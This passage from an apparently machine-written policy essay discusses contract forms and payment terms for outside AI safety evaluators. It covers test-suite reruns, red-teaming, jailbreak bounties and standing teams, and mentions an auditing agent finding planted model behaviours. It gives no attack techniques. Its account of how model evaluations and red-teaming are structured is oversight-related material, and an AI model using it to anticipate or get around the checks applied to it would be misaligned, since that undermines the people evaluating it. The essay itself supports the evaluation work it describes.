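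The agent in *AuditBench* ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models would probably find more, and may need less help from people in choosing tools and reading results. But in two of the experiments with AI agents, people still had to read transcripts. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts that someone had to review. An evaluator could run such an agent in full, hand over a perfect computing log, and save money by not reading most of the transcripts.

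## Which contract suits which evaluation?

The right contract depends mostly on how much of the work the buyer can describe beforehand and check afterwards. The table lists suggested terms for four common jobs. All are inferences from other trades and the stopping model, because no study has compared contract forms for AI evaluators.

| Job | Payment | Effort terms | Checks | Main remaining weakness |
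|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a standard test suite | Fixed price | Named tasks, attempts, token limits and number of transcripts to read | A second evaluator reruns a few tasks and rereads some transcripts | The suite may not show the most the model can do |
| Open-ended expert red-teaming | Costs plus a fee, with a small cost share | Named staff, minimum hours, cost ceiling | Audit of time records; repeat of a random tenth of the work | Testers may run out of good ideas without anyone noticing |
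| Testing a safeguard whose faults are easy to prove | Hourly pay for a set block of time, then a bounty | Questions fixed in advance; a log of failed attacks | Someone reruns every reported attack | Testers ignore dangers outside the listed questions |
| Standing team inside a developer | Fixed sum for an agreed level of effort over several years | Named full-time staff; written rights of access | Planted faults; a published account of the work | The team may grow too close to its host |

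### Rerunning a standard test suite

A fixed price suits a rerun because the buyer can specify almost everything that matters. This is an inference from services such as garbage collection and French city buses, where contractors with a strong incentive to save money cut costs, apparently without much harm to quality.

The evaluator's main temptation is to skip reading the transcripts. Running AISI's 71 cyber tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 in computing. Reading all 355 transcripts at ten minutes each would take 59 hours. At the $220 hourly rate, that would cost about $13,000, nearly four-fifths of the combined total. The contract should therefore state how many transcripts people must read. A second evaluator could reread a random 36 of them in six hours for about $1,300.

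If the buyer also wants elicitation, it can pay for that part by the hour. Federal rules encourage this kind of split by requiring an official who cannot use a fixed price for a whole contract to consider using one for part of it (*FAR Overhaul*).

### Open-ended red-teaming

Reimbursing red-teamers' costs removes the reward for stopping early, but the recommendation to do so is based more on theory than on measurement. The closest direct evidence is the study of American government audits, which found only a correlation between fixed fees and more substandard work. Cities often choose to buy legal advice by the hour, but that doesn't show whether hourly contracts work. The repeat check is modelled on Gujarat's back-checks, which were only one of several reforms there.

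Here are specimen terms for the invented job of 1,000 hours:

1. **Payment.** The developer reimburses the evaluator's actual costs, which both sides expect to be $200,000, up to a ceiling of $240,000. It also pays a fee of $20,000. The evaluator keeps 10% of any saving below $200,000 and bears 10% of any cost above it.
2. **Hours.** The evaluator's named staff work at least 1,000 hours. If they work fewer, the fee falls in proportion and the evaluator keeps none of the saving.
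3. **Access.** The evaluator can use the model for six weeks. The developer keeps the same version available for a further month so that someone else can repeat the tests.
4. **Records.** The evaluator records each person's hours by day and keeps every prompt, reply and note on odd results. An outside accountant checks the time records, and a third party holds the logs.
5. **Repeat check.** After the report arrives, the third party picks a tenth of the work at random, and a second evaluator repeats it at the developer's expense.
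6. **False records.** An evaluator that falsifies its records repays everything it received.

The fee does not depend on what the evaluator finds. An evaluator that openly stopped at 400 hours would earn $8,000 instead of $20,000. One that secretly stopped there and billed for 1,000 hours would gain $120,000 but risk having to repay $220,000. Cheating would therefore lose money on average if the audit and the repeat check together caught it at least 55% of the time.

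The table compares the cost of these terms with that of a fixed price alone. It assumes that the developer supplies the computing in every case and that the second evaluator charges $220 an hour and takes as long as the first. The $5,000 for the accountant and log storage is a guess, as are the 40 hours of the developer's own time, at $200 an hour.

| | Bare fixed price | Specimen terms, 1,000 hours | Specimen terms, 1,200 hours |
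|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment to the evaluator | $220,000 | $220,000 | $256,000 |
| Repeat check | $0 | $22,000 | $26,400 |
| Accountant and log storage | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Developer's extra staff time | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | $220,000 | $255,000 | $295,400 |

The specimen terms cost 16% more than the fixed price if the job takes 1,000 hours, and 34% more if it reaches the ceiling. The job is quite likely to reach the ceiling, because an evaluator that gains a quarter as much from a find as the developer does would choose to work 1,397 hours at a 10% share if there were no ceiling.

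If the fixed-price evaluator would have stopped at 400 hours, the extra $35,000 raises the chance of catching a serious fault from 60% to 90%. With one model in five faulty and a find worth $4.36 million, that improvement is worth about $260,000 per job. Even if the testers worked at half the usual rate, their extra searching would be worth about $71,000.

If the fixed-price evaluator would have done the full search anyway, the developer gets only reassurance for the $35,000. The specimen terms are worth their cost if the developer thinks there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that a fixed-price evaluator would stop at 400 hours, or one in six if the job runs to the ceiling.

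### Testing a safeguard

Anyone with access to the model can rerun a jailbreak to check it, so it is easier to pay for results when the job is finding jailbreaks than in the other three jobs. The best evidence that larger rewards work is Google's experience paying people to report software flaws, though that was not an experiment.

A bounty alone is still a poor way to get a convincing null result. In the earlier illustration, every model has a fault, and the chance of missing it halves every 50 hours. A tester offered a $50,000 bounty plans about 90 hours of work and finds the fault 71% of the time, which costs the developer about $36,000 on average. A tester paid $220 an hour for 200 hours costs $44,000 and finds it 94% of the time. The hourly contract is slightly cheaper per fault found, and if the tester finds nothing, the developer at least has the tester's log.

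A bounty can then bring in people who search differently from the paid team. The developer should keep the bounty separate from any evaluator that writes an overall judgment of the model's safety, as OpenAI already does.

### A standing team inside a developer

A standing team will do many different tasks, not all of which can be listed at the start. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument supports pay that does not depend on the few things the developer can measure, together with limits on the team's outside work. Six people each working 1,800 hours a year at $220 an hour would cost about $2.4 million a year. Funding for several years, preferably from someone other than the developer, would make the team less afraid of losing its place after a critical report.

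The evidence on inspectors working inside the organisation they inspect is mixed. Public supervisors stationed in Brazil's privately run prisons seem to have protected quality, but factory auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the same factory before. Replacing a third of the team each year might keep most of the team's knowledge while bringing in people who have no friends at the organisation. However, AI safety evaluation has few qualified testers to rotate.

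As some of the team's tests become routine, the funder could move them to a fixed price. Part 16 similarly advises federal officials to avoid prolonged use of cost-reimbursement or time-and-materials contracts once experience makes firmer pricing possible.

### What US agencies may use

A private developer can agree to any of these terms, but a federal agency has to follow the rules on contract types in Part 16 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which are still changing. The Department of Commerce (2025), whose National Institute of Standards and Technology houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set 15 January 2026 as the date for adopting the text of the FAR overhaul. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that the council proposed a permanent version of Part 16 on 18 September, with comments due by 19 October.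 The council has given no date for the final rule.

The current text sets these conditions:

| Form | When an agency may use it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Firm fixed price | It can specify the work clearly and set a fair price at the start | A written explanation if the work is research and development |
| Fixed price for a level of effort | It wants an investigation or study that it cannot define more clearly | Agreed effort, and reasonable assurance that less would not be enough |
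| Cost reimbursement | It cannot define the work, or estimate its cost, well enough for a fixed price | An approved plan, a suitable accounting system and staff to monitor the work |
| Labour-hour | It cannot estimate the extent, duration or cost of the work with confidence | A written finding that no other form is suitable, a ceiling price and surveillance |
| Fixed ceiling, with the price settled afterwards | It wants a small, short research project and cannot agree a fair firm price | A suitable accounting system, prompt settlement and senior approval |

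The agency's choice of contract depends largely on how it classifies the evaluation. If the evaluation is a commercial service, the agency cannot reimburse costs, and Part 12 of the rules puts further limits on hourly pay. A test that an evaluator sells in much the same form to several developers may count as a commercial service. If the evaluation is research and development, the agency has more choice and does not need its head's approval for a large contract.

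Whether a standing team's contract is classified as level-of-effort could matter, because the head of the Commerce Department must approve such contracts once they reach $10 million. At about $2.4 million a year, a five-year contract would cost about $11.9 million and exceed that threshold, while a four-year contract would cost about $9.5 million.

The last form in the table is obscure but could suit a small red-teaming job. Agencies can use it only for research estimated to cost no more than the simplified acquisition threshold, generally $350,000 since October 2025. The agency and the evaluator agree on a ceiling price at the start and settle the final price after the work, when the agency can see how many hours the evaluator recorded. The rules still count this as a fixed-price contract.

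An agency that reimburses costs also has to monitor the evaluator's spending. The older codified rule, *16.301-3 Limitations* (2025), required government surveillance to give reasonable assurance that the contractor used efficient methods and effective cost controls. The overhaul text instead requires the agency to have enough staff before it awards the contract, including a representative to monitor performance and cost controls. For hourly contracts, it keeps the word "surveillance" because the contractor earns nothing extra by working efficiently. Either way, the official monitoring the contract can check timesheets but may not know enough about AI to judge the testing.

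These procedures take time, which an agency may not have before a model's release. In *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16*, Wiley predicts delays to cost-reimbursement and hourly contracts because agency heads must approve the large ones and can delegate little of that work. An agency in a hurry could use a letter contract, which lets the evaluator start before the two sides settle the terms. The government's liability is limited to half the estimated cost, or $110,000 for the invented job at its usual price. An agency that expects to buy many evaluations could save time by agreeing on standard clauses and pricing methods with several evaluators in advance.

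Wiley also expects agencies to use more fixed-price contracts with an award fee for something other than cost, since these contracts do not need the special approval. An agency could pay the fee when an evaluation passes a repeat check. But if the check caught a short search four times in five, the fee would have to be about $150,000 to offset the $120,000 that an evaluator saves by stopping at 400 hours. A level-of-effort contract seems a better choice.

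### Britain and the European Union

British law gives the buyer more freedom to choose the type of contract. The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, regulates how public bodies choose suppliers and manage contracts, but does not make a fixed price the default. AISI could therefore pay an evaluator by the hour without first showing that a fixed price was unsuitable, though it would still have to show value for money.

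Defence purchasing is stricter. The Single Source Contract Regulations 2014 set out the pricing methods for most British defence contracts worth at least £5 million that the government awards without competition. These methods include fixed prices, cost-plus and target-cost incentives. The regulations also control the costs and profit that the supplier can charge.

The EU's main procurement directive, 2014/24, deals mainly with choosing suppliers fairly and does not prescribe how to pay them. It covers research services only if the buyer pays the full cost and is the only one to benefit. Britain similarly exempts research that benefits the public. An evaluation that produced new published methods might be exempt under either set of rules, but a private test for one agency probably would not be. The European Commission buys under a separate Financial Regulation, so a national agency cannot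 simply copy its terms.

### Small nonprofits and grants

Cost reimbursement can be hard for a small evaluator to get, even where it would be the fairest form of payment. An article on Wifcon, a federal contracting website, describes a National Institutes of Health competition reserved for small businesses. The government excluded one bidder, Shivoy, because it had not submitted the required proof that its accounting system was adequate. GAO, which rules on such disputes, denied Shivoy's protest in 2019, so the missing proof was enough to exclude the company regardless of the quality of its work.

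A small evaluator also needs cash to pay its staff until the reimbursement arrives. In the worked example, it could have to cover most of $200,000 for a month or more. A private developer can help by paying monthly in advance and correcting the amount later. It could also pay an hourly rate, which requires reliable timesheets but not a full account of the evaluator's overheads.

Grants are better when the funder wants to build up the field and does not need a particular report. The US Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 makes a similar distinction, with agencies using contracts to buy things for the government's own use and grants to support a public purpose. Money to develop new tests, train red-teamers or set up an accounting system supports a public purpose. Federal grantees generally cannot keep a profit, but those without a negotiated overhead rate can usually charge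 15% of most direct costs for overhead.

The form of payment matters for grants too. Many EU research grants reimburse actual costs. Others pay a lump sum for completed stages of work, which gives the grantee much the same reason to economise as a fixed price does. A grant does not give an evaluator the right to test an unreleased model, so the evaluator would still need an agreement with the developer for a test that must inform a release decision.

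### Objections

Cost-based pay gives an evaluator a reason to pad its hours. Under the specimen terms, 200 needless hours would bring in $40,000 of reimbursed costs and reduce the evaluator's fee by only $4,000, which is attractive if salaried staff would otherwise be idle. But padding is the smaller risk if the buyer can set a sensible ceiling. The ceiling limits the developer's extra payment to $36,000, while a fixed-price evaluator that stops 600 hours early still collects its full price and costs the developer about $260,000 in missed finds. A buyer that doesn't know how long the work should take has less protection, and might start with a small contract to find out.

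Reputation and a sense of mission may already keep effort high. An evaluator that cares about finding faults as much as the developer does would work all 1,000 hours even under a fixed price. But if a full search takes 1,200 hours, that evaluator loses $20,000 under the fixed price, whereas it would earn $16,000 under the specimen terms. It may also lose the contract to a less careful rival. An evaluator that plans to work only 400 hours can bid $100,000 and still make its usual profit, but one that plans a full search would lose money on any bid below $200,000. Reimbursing costs therefore helps conscientious evaluators stay in business.

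Access clearly matters more than the contract when a developer gives its evaluators only a week. In the example, five testers would catch the fault 37% of the time in one week under any contract, and could catch it 90% of the time in five weeks. But longer access also gives them more room to do less than they could, so the form of contract matters more as access improves. Independence is a separate problem that may also matter more than the contract, because none of these payment terms would stop an evaluator from hiding a fault to please the developer.

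A contract can at least make access more definite. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that a contract could name:

- black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update;
- limited access to the model's internal workings with substantial information, for a model with much greater abilities than the last one;
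- full access, including the ability to train the model further, for cases where the decision to release it depends on the results.

The first level of access would be enough for many reruns of a standard suite. Red-teamers would often need the second level, and a standing team would often need the third. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that wider access takes up developers' staff time and raises the risk of leaks, including accidental leaks by evaluators who work for several developers. They think developers can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries use, such as temporary accounts and a single staff coordinator.

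The lessons from defence may not carry over to AI, because AI evaluators may be under less pressure to keep any one client than defence firms are. A weapons maker may have no other customer for a specialised production line, whereas a red team can take most of its skills to another developer. The two markets are similar in having few sellers. Brown and colleagues explain that a buyer of a complex product can become locked in to its supplier because no rival has made the necessary investments. An AI developer that distrusts its evaluator may likewise have only one or two alternatives.

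Defence research is also weak on some of the points that matter here. For its *Product Characteristics and Contract Type Report* (2013), NIGP, an association of public buyers, asked 960 federal contacts to rate how hard 29 products were to specify and make, but only 38 did. The report compares these ratings with 2,421 Pentagon contracts and advises buyers not to treat the government's preference for fixed prices as an absolute rule. That advice seems sensible, but the comparison cannot show which contracts produced better work. The recommendations for AI evaluators therefore rely more on theory and studies of inspection than on defence overruns or termination rates, which probably do not apply to AI evaluations.

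The case for flexible contracts is stronger when the work changes quickly, because the developer may replace the model halfway through the job. Past prices are also a less useful guide. AISI needed far longer to find a universal jailbreak in one model than in another released six months earlier, so a fixed price based on the earlier model would have been much too low for the later one. A minimum number of hours can go out of date just as quickly, particularly as AI agents take over more of the testing, so buyers should set a new minimum for each model.
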